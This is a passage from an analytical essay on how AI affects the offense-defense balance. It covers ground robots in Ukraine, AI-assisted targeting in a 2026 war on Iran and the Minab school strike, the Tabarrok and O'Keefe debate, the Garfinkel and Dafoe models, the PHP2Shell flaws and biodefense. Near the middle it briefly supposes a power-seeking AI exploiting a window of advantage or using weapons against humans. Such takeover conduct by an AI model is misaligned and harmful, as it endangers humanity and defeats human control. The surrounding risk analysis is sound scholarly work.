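| 300 soldiers and 700 robots | 300 | 2% | 6 | 70 |

The number of soldiers hit falls by 40%, but the risk to each remaining soldier doubles and the army loses 70 machines a day. Casualties could therefore fall even as the battlefield becomes more dangerous for anyone still on it. A government that loses fewer soldiers may also find it easier to keep a war going, which could increase civilian deaths and the total death toll.

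Soldiers can end up doing the robots' work again when an army runs out of robots. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, reports a Ukrainian claim that these losses forced Russia to use soldiers and armoured vehicles for supply runs again. The count of over 4,000 is doubtful, since Ukraine's General Staff gave a total of only 3,213 for the whole war. Robots also leave some people in danger, because enemy drones target the crews and mechanics who operate and repair them. Neither side has shown that machines can hold a position for long without people.

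### A thousand targets in a day

The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is the clearest case so far of AI reducing the attacker's shortage of attention. American planners used Palantir's Maven Smart System to combine intelligence and plan strikes. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites officials who said Maven identified priority targets and helped choose weapons for them. Planning that once took hours or days took minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

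*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, or about one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 in the first month. AI alone doesn't explain this pace, which also required hundreds of aircraft and missiles, and planners had presumably prepared many of the targets before the war.

The strikes killed Iran's supreme leader but did not win the war, and nearly nine months later Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) also treats the campaign as another failure of strategic air power. This fits Dupuy's view that a weapon's capacity to destroy does not reliably predict what it achieves.

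### What is known about Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives an estimate of 120 children killed. A UN mission counted 157 deaths in all, and Klare gives more than 170.

The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Satellite images cited by Air Force Times show that a wall separating them went up between 2013 and 2016. The school had its own website. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a military investigation had found the United States responsible, but the US government had still not officially acknowledged this in September.

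Several reports agree that the intelligence was out of date. An analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, says the note went unseen because military systems weren't connected. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's sources, who said that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence.

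AI's role is much less clear. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor's sources blamed people. But EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) says an unreleased Pentagon review listed reliance on the system among the causes, along with old intelligence and cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm. David Petraeus, a retired American general, says he believes a human made the final decision.

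Accounts also differ on how the military used Claude, Anthropic's language model, with Maven. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times says Claude helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but doesn't directly create targets. Nobody has publicly shown that Claude had any role in choosing the school.

These explanations can all be partly true. People may have left an old entry in a database, software may have passed it on, and a hurried reviewer may have approved it. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so it is impossible to say whether a slower process without AI would have caught the mistake.

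There were probably enough people to check the first day's 1,000 targets. Spending an hour comparing each target with recent images would have taken 1,000 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 125 reviewers. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation, and they need time to do it. Checking matters more as the number of targets grows. If 1% of 13,000 targets were wrong, that would be 130 mistaken strikes, and doubling the number of targets at the same error rate would double the mistakes.

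### Why civilians gain little from soldiers' tactics

Soldiers survive by moving, hiding and spreading out, but a school can't move or hide, and its pupils have to gather in one place. If a school's location is on a target list, an army's skill at dispersing does not protect the pupils.

Hiding would usually make civilians less safe. Their safety depends on the attacker having accurate, current information to recognise them as civilians, and being willing to spare them. AI could help with recognition, since software can compare new satellite images with old ones and flag a new wall or playground. After Minab, US Central Command expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Better recognition does not protect civilians whom an attacker wants to hit. Ukrainians told Hudson Institute researchers that Russian drone pilots train on civilians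 in Kherson.

Power stations, ports and data centres can't be moved out of the way of an attack, although owners of data centres can move some data to another country. On 1 March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and disrupted banks and businesses, as Kasapoğlu recounts. Russia launched more than 8,000 long-range drones and decoys at Ukrainian cities in May 2026, about twice as many as a year earlier. Civilians depend on interceptors, shelters, repairs and spare capacity against such attacks, so they can become less safe even while soldiers' loss rates fall.

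### Would AI drones matter in a war with China?

In *America's Drone Delusion* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), Justin Bronk, an airpower researcher at the British institute RUSI, argues that small drones would matter much less in a war over Taiwan than in Ukraine. He points out that they suit a static land war in which neither side controls the air. A war over Taiwan would take place mostly at sea and in the air, across thousands of miles, but the longest-range fibre-optic drones in common use reach about 15 miles.

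Drones that could cross those distances are expensive. Bronk expects the better uncrewed jets that accompany fighters to cost $20–30 million each, and even simple long-range attack drones to cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The data links and processors needed for swarming add to the price. An air force can't afford to lose hundreds of these drones every day, so it can't use them in large, expendable numbers. China has concentrated on crewed aircraft, warships and missiles, even though it has the world's largest drone industry.

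Bronk makes exceptions, such as Taiwan, which could use hundreds of thousands of small drones against troops landing on its beaches, where distances are short. His argument is mostly about who would win and only indirectly about how many soldiers would be hit, so it doesn't rule out AI making infantry combat far deadlier wherever infantry do fight.

Bronk also thinks people overrate drones in Ukraine. Russian aircraft drop hundreds of glide bombs a week, each weighing 500 to 3,000 kilograms, from more than 40 miles behind the front. These bombs destroy deep shelters that a small drone could hardly damage, and Bronk blames them more than drones for Ukraine's loss of key positions. Soldiers who dig in to escape drones become fixed targets for the bombs. AI that found shelters more reliably would make this combination deadlier, even if the drones did not improve.

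### When would the offset hold?

One useful measure is the number of drones an army uses per enemy casualty, which was very roughly eight for Ukraine in 2025. Casualty totals are less useful on their own because they also depend on the number of attacks.

| Outcome | Condition | Sign to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| The offset holds | Interceptors, jamming, decoys and camouflage improve about as fast as drones | Drones used per casualty stay level or rise, and loss rates in similar attacks don't increase |
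| It weakens | New drone software spreads faster than armies can equip and train soldiers against it | Losses jump after each new type of guidance and take longer to come down |
| It fails | Cheap drones can find and hit still, hidden soldiers without a pilot, in numbers that defences can't stop | Dug-in defenders lose soldiers about as fast as attacking infantry, even in fog and under heavy jamming |
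| Machines replace it | Robots do most of the supply and assault work, and armies can replace them quickly | Human casualties fall while robot losses rise and the number of missions stays level or grows |

More than one of these could happen in the same war. An army with plenty of robots and interceptors might keep its losses low while an enemy without them suffered the full effect of the new weapons. Biddle expected a similar difference between armies that had mastered the modern system and those that had not.

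## Can societies adapt to AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks?

An army can respond to drones by buying interceptors, sending robots forward or digging deeper, but a hospital that loses its computers to hackers or a city where a new disease is spreading needs other kinds of protection. AI could help attackers find flaws in software and give people with little training in biology some of the expertise they lack. History provides some evidence on whether societies would adapt to such attacks as armies adapted to the machine gun, and in 2023 the writer Maxwell Tabarrok argued that this evidence is reassuring.

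### Six centuries of war deaths

Many people expect AI to make successful attacks easier relative to defense. Tabarrok replied that earlier technological revolutions had hardly changed this offense-defense balance.

Tabarrok's main evidence was an Our World in Data chart of war deaths per head of world population from 1400 to 2013. Most of the data comes from a catalogue of conflicts by the political scientist Peter Brecke and covers civilians as well as soldiers. The rate fluctuates widely but has almost no long-run trend. Tabarrok pointed out that it was about the same in 1640, when people fought with swords and horses, as in 1940, when they had tanks and bombers.

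Tabarrok made a similar argument about computers. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, so anyone can now carry more computing power in a pocket than IBM had produced by then. Yet viruses and ransomware have never endangered a large share of the online economy. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a million-fold, with no noticeable change in biological attacks. He concluded that people who expect AI to be different bear the burden of proof.

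Tabarrok also suggested that this stability exists because attackers have to defend themselves too. Invaders must hold what they conquer and hackers must protect their own computers, so a technology that favours attack both helps and threatens the same people. He expected AI to change the world enormously, but more in the way the industrial revolution did than by letting small terrorist groups destroy countries.

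The chart makes changes in the death rate look smaller than they were because its scale is logarithmic, so each step up the axis multiplies the rate by ten. Most of the line lies between about 1 and 100 deaths a year per 100,000 people, which in a world of eight billion would mean between 80,000 and 8 million deaths a year. The chart also averages the rate over 15 years, which lowers the peaks. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population in six years, or 500 per 100,000 a year, but spread over 15 years that is 200 a year.

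### Do war deaths measure the right thing?

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, wrote the fullest reply. He agreed that the lack of a trend was interesting but denied that war deaths measure the offense-defense balance. The balance describes a particular attacker and defender fighting over a specific thing, usually territory. Theory also doesn't settle whether deaths should rise or fall when attacking gets easier. Wars may be more common when attacking is easy, but they may be longer and deadlier when defending is easy, as in the First World War.

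O'Keefe thought changes in territory might be a better guide. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30% of the world's land. He was confident that the four largest political units of 100,000 years ago controlled far less than 1%, which suggests that conquerors have done well over the very long run.

Several of Tabarrok's readers added that war deaths depend mostly on how many people a state can mobilise and how many deaths it will accept before it gives up. Their objection is sound, and it means the chart can't show that the offense-defense balance was stable. Soldiers' daily loss rates fell perhaps tenfold between 1815 and 1945, but the chart shows no such fall because armies grew and fought on many more days.

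The evidence on hacking has a similar problem. People keep their savings and medical records online only because they can mostly protect them there. If defence had been harder, the internet would be smaller, and hackers might still threaten only a small part of it. One reader suggested looking at security spending as a share of all computer spending. That share has changed a good deal.

Encryption is a clear case in which the balance between attack and defense changed. In the Second World War, teams of mathematicians broke German codes. Today anyone can download encryption that, as far as anyone knows, no government can break directly. The change helps defenders, but it contradicts the claim that the balance rarely changes.

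Cheap genome sequencing is also a poor test. It helps doctors identify outbreaks and design vaccines, so it may favour defenders anyway. It has been affordable for only about a decade, and earlier price falls would not have helped terrorists who still could not afford it.

### How far could the death rate swing?

Other readers accepted that the death rate returns to its usual range, but asked how high it might rise first. If annual deaths from pandemics rose 10,000-fold from 1 per 100,000, a tenth of humanity would die in a year. O'Keefe made a similar point about conquest. Stronger neighbours have destroyed or permanently subdued many societies, and those societies were not helped when the neighbour's advantage later faded. A power-seeking AI system might need only one such period of advantage. Both replies also succeed, and neither depends on a long-run trend.

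O'Keefe also doubted that every attacker must defend itself. People need breathable air, but an AI with its own power stations and repair robots might not, so it could use weapons it needed no defence against. One reader objected that an AI would at first still depend on human workers. That does limit the argument, but Tabarrok's explanation also does not cover the few people who are willing to die in their own attacks.

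O'Keefe also argued, less convincingly, that the worst wars had become deadlier, since none before 1600 had killed more than 100 people per 100,000 in a year. A reader replied that a few enormous wars dominate such data, so a handful of peaks can't establish a trend. O'Keefe later said the analysis had moved him significantly away from this argument.

Only surviving societies keep records, so nobody could look back on six centuries that ended in extinction. But this selection effect would hide only disasters that killed nearly everyone. Historians can still see disasters that killed a third of a population, and there should probably be more of those if extinction had been a serious risk. The chart omits one of the largest disasters, the European diseases that killed perhaps most of the people of the Americas after 1492, because these were not war deaths.

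Tabarrok's argument still counts against anyone who predicts disaster merely because a technology is powerful and cheap. They should explain why defenders would fail to respond. But the chart doesn't justify demanding strong proof from people who worry about rare catastrophes. A 1% chance of losing a tenth of humanity amounts to 8 million expected deaths, as many as in a year at the top of the chart's usual range.

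### When does more effort help the defender?

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked how the balance between offense and defense changes when both sides invest more. They used a function that gives an attack's expected success for each level of effort by the attacker and the defender. In two simple models, of an invasion and of a search for software flaws, more effort on both sides first helps the attacker and then the defender.

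In the invasion example, a front has ten points where an attacker might break through. Each point has room for one unit of troops, and an attacker needs twice the defender's numbers to get past. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so he spreads his force evenly.

- With one unit each, the defender has a tenth of a unit at every point. The attacker puts everything at one point, and 0.8 of a unit gets through (1 − 2 × 0.1).
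- With two units each, 1.2 units get through at two points.
- With five units each, the defender has half a unit everywhere, and nothing gets through.

The software model is about zero-days, which are flaws that attackers know about but the people who could fix them do not. If a program has *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, then:

expected zero-days = *A* × (*N* − *D*) ÷ *N*

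The fraction is the chance that the defender has missed any given flaw the attacker finds. The table uses Garfinkel and Dafoe's example of ten flaws. Its last column adds the chance that the attacker has at least one zero-day, assuming each side finds a random selection of the flaws.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 10 | Expected zero-days | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
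| 2 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 5 | 2.5 | over 99% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

The expected number of flaws that the attacker finds and the defender misses is highest when each side finds half of all the flaws. But if the attacker needs only one such flaw, the chance of getting in barely falls until the defender has found every flaw. If there are ten flaws and each side finds nine, the attacker fails only if both missed the same one, which happens one time in ten.

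The basic model assumes that attackers and defenders find software flaws independently of each other. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that highly optimised tools might lead both sides to the same flaws, which would help defenders. The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws. In practice, defenders would have to find the great majority of flaws faster than programmers create them.

A bigger problem for real networks is that the model treats a flaw as harmless as soon as the defender finds it. Somebody still has to write a fix, and everyone has to install it. If defenders fix only a share *p* of the flaws they find before attackers can use them, the formula becomes:

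usable flaws = *A* × (1 − *p* × *D* ÷ *N*)

If defenders fix in time only half of the flaws they find (*p* = 50%), the attacker has 3.75 usable flaws when each side finds five and 5 when each finds all ten, so the stage that favours defenders never arrives. With equal effort, better bug finding keeps helping attackers unless defenders fix in time more than half of the flaws they find.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

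About 70% of websites run on the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let a stranger take control of a server. The flaws, which researchers called PHP2Shell, had been in the software for more than a decade.

A developer noticed the first signs of one flaw in 2024, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). At the time, nobody knew how to exploit it, and every proposed fix risked breaking something else. The security team made decisions by consensus and could not agree, so the fix stalled repeatedly for months. The foundation, which funds much of PHP's development, calls this a "structural failure".

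On 11 August 2026, OpenAI and the security firm Calif, both using AI, independently reported the same underlying problem, this time with a way to exploit it. This fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's suggestion that similar tools find similar flaws, but it is a single case, and both teams had good reason to examine such widely used software.

Fixing the flaws took another ten weeks, during which the developers kept them secret and the largest hosting companies prepared. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell* that, according to OpenAI, advanced AI had found the flaws before attackers did. But attackers learned of the flaws before the public got the fixes. Amazon's decoy servers caught an attempted attack on 17 October, according to Reput.io's *Reputation Radar #17* (2026). Amazon could not say how the attackers had learned of the flaws. Details began to circulate online on 20 October, two days before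 the planned release.

Operators were slow to install the fixes at first. *Reputation Radar #17* cites figures from the security company Qualys showing that about 199,000 of 156 million PHP installations (0.13%) had them within 12 hours. This may be an undercount, because some suppliers repair old versions without changing the version number. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell that it had worked. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* notes that there is no official fix for version 8.1 and older.

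Even so, the feared wave of attacks did not come that week. By 26 October, researchers had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. One researcher had confirmed 35 successful break-ins on decoy servers he had set up to be easier to attack. The security firm Palo Alto Networks withdrew its claim that attackers had used the flaws against a European government agency.

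Two days later, however, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that hackers linked to China had used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported that PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws in mid-November, including one left by an incomplete repair in October.

Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, mostly credited the secret preparation, but also thought defenders had been lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit. It is hard to judge how much each mattered. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked in December whether the industry had overreacted. The low count of known victims does not settle that question, because attackers who steal data quietly may go undetected for months.

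Having the big hosts install a fix in secret, before a flaw is announced, could protect more sites than speeding up installation afterwards. As a rough calculation, suppose that half of the remaining vulnerable sites install the fix every ten days after the announcement. If attackers need 30 days to build a reliable attack, 12.5% of sites are still vulnerable when it is ready. If AI cuts that time to two days, 87% are still vulnerable. Installing fixes twice as fast lowers that share only to 76%. If hosts that run 60% of all sites install the fix before the announcement, the share falls to 35%, even if the other sites install it at the original rate.

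### How the defender's options compare with a soldier's

Most of a soldier's ways to stay alive have some counterpart in defence against hackers and disease.

| On the battlefield | Against hackers | Against disease |
|---|---|---|
| Cover | Installing fixes | Vaccines, masks and clean air |
| Dispersion | Isolating computers from one another | Distancing and quarantine |
| Scouts and sentries | AI-assisted bug finding, network monitoring | Testing people and sewage |
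| Reserves | Backups and spare systems | Stockpiles and hospital beds |
| Keeping weapons from the enemy | Limits on access to the most capable AI | The same limits, and checks on orders for DNA |

A programmer who fixes a flaw in PHP fixes it for everyone who installs the update, whereas a foxhole protects only the soldiers in it. But when 70% of websites share the same code, they resemble the tightly packed crowd in Dupuy's lethality index, because one flaw can reach nearly all of them. More varied software would disperse the targets, but each program would then have fewer people maintaining it.

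Disconnecting a computer from the network can protect it when a flaw has no fix yet, but a disconnected computer can't do much work, just as a soldier can't do much from inside a dugout. A hospital can separate its medical devices from its office email, but it can't stay offline for long.

AI-assisted bug finding was the most impressive part of the defence, but it also made more work for the people who had to check the reports and fix the flaws. From July to mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 confirmed flaws and dealt with more than 100 reports that were wrong, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. The PHP Foundation says AI helps to sort the reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every fix. Whittaker says reports are rising while the number of contributors stays about the same. In the formula above, finding more flaws raises *D*, but a shortage of people keeps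 *p* low.

### Defending against disease

Defence against disease is slower than defence against cyberattacks because vaccines, unlike software patches, have to be physically made and delivered. In the Covid-19 pandemic, Western regulators authorised the first vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. Governments and vaccine researchers have since set a goal of 100 days. Even then, an outbreak that doubles every week would grow about 20,000-fold in that time if nobody changed their behaviour.

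Early detection is therefore very valuable. If health officials notice such an outbreak when 100 people have it, two million could have caught it by day 100. If they notice three weeks earlier, when there are about 12 cases, about 250,000 would have caught it by then. Routine testing of sewage and travellers could provide some of that time, but only if somebody pays for it in years without an outbreak.

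Protective equipment can work before anyone has identified the disease. An outbreak shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average:

new infections per case = starting number × share that gets past each protection

Suppose each case would infect three people on average without any countermeasures. If masks and cleaner air block half of those infections, the number falls to 1.5. If a partly distributed vaccine blocks 40% of the rest, it falls to 0.9, and the outbreak dies out, though neither measure alone would have been enough to end it.

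Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for future research. In their terms, vaccines seem unlikely to cover every gap, since each protects against one disease or a few related ones. Filters and good respirators protect against many airborne diseases at once, so heavy spending on them might eventually reach the stage that favours defenders. Installing filters in enough buildings would take years.

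Limits on access reduce the number of people who can attempt an attack. DNA suppliers can check orders and customers, and AI companies can train their models to refuse dangerous requests. But attackers can turn to the least careful supplier, and such checks weaken as expertise spreads. Still, lack of skill has been a real barrier. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet its attempts at biological attacks in the 1990s failed. Such attacks have been rare, but that is less reassuring if AI can supply the missing skill.

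### Using a head start

A new AI capability usually reaches a few companies first and everyone else later. Some policy analysts call the time in between an "adaptation buffer" and want governments to use it to build defences. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has a similar idea called defensive acceleration, which means developing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones.

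PHP's developers had such a head start. They scanned their code with Anthropic's Claude Mythos model and received an audit through an OpenAI programme, and the companies kept the flaws secret for 67 days before the first known attempt to use them. That was enough time to protect the largest hosts but not the owners of millions of smaller sites. In general:

spare time = time until a capability spreads − time to build and install the defence

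If a capability takes a year to spread, a software fix that takes three months would be ready nine months early, but new ventilation for a country's schools, which might take ten years, would be nine years late. A head start therefore helps most with defences that are quick to install, unless governments start on the slow ones long before they know exactly what they will face.

People can also waste the time. PHP's developers had two years' warning of the underlying problem, but made it their top priority only after somebody showed how to exploit it.

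The blog The Course Correct raises a different objection, that defensive technology may not make the world safer. In its example, a country builds impenetrable walls against one neighbour. A second neighbour has secret biological weapons but has never used them, for fear that the disease would spread back across the border. The walls remove that fear, so defending against the first neighbour can expose the country to attack by the second.

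The Course Correct also argues that defences may do little to deter attackers, and that communities worried about catastrophic risks have neglected alliances, investigations and other work for political institutions. It gives anti-missile systems as an example of a defence that can be destabilising, because a country safe from retaliation may feel freer to attack. This objection is serious when the likely attackers are states, but much weaker for a lone terrorist, whom better air filters in hospitals would not prompt to build a weapon. The blog accepts that some defensive technologies are promising, especially in biology, if people choose them carefully.

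### When one success is enough

On the battlefield, a defence that works 99% of the time is excellent, because an army can survive the other 1%. Against a biological attack that could spread worldwide, the same defence might leave a 1% chance of catastrophe. The total risk grows with the number of groups capable of an attack, just as a soldier's risk grows with the number of days spent fighting. The numbers below are invented, and calculated on the assumption that the groups act independently.

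| Capable groups | Yearly chance for each | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

If AI multiplies the number of capable groups by a hundred, defences have to become about a hundred times better to keep the risk the same. In this model, limiting access and improving defences therefore reduce risk in much the same way, so a society can do less of one if it does more of the other.

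Deterrence does little against anonymous or suicidal attackers, and civilians can't do much of what kept soldiers alive. They can't easily spread out, because their work and schools are in cities, and few will train for an attack that may never come. Most of their protection has to work without their help, as automatic updates and clean air do.

Armies improved their tactics by losing battles and trying again. Defenders of computer networks can also learn from failure, because most intrusions are survivable and new ones arrive every week. PHP's developers, for example, are already changing how they make decisions after failing to agree on a fix. Defenders against engineered diseases have far less to learn from. Natural outbreaks give health services some practice, but they don't prepare them for an attacker who can choose when to strike and look for gaps in a country's defences.
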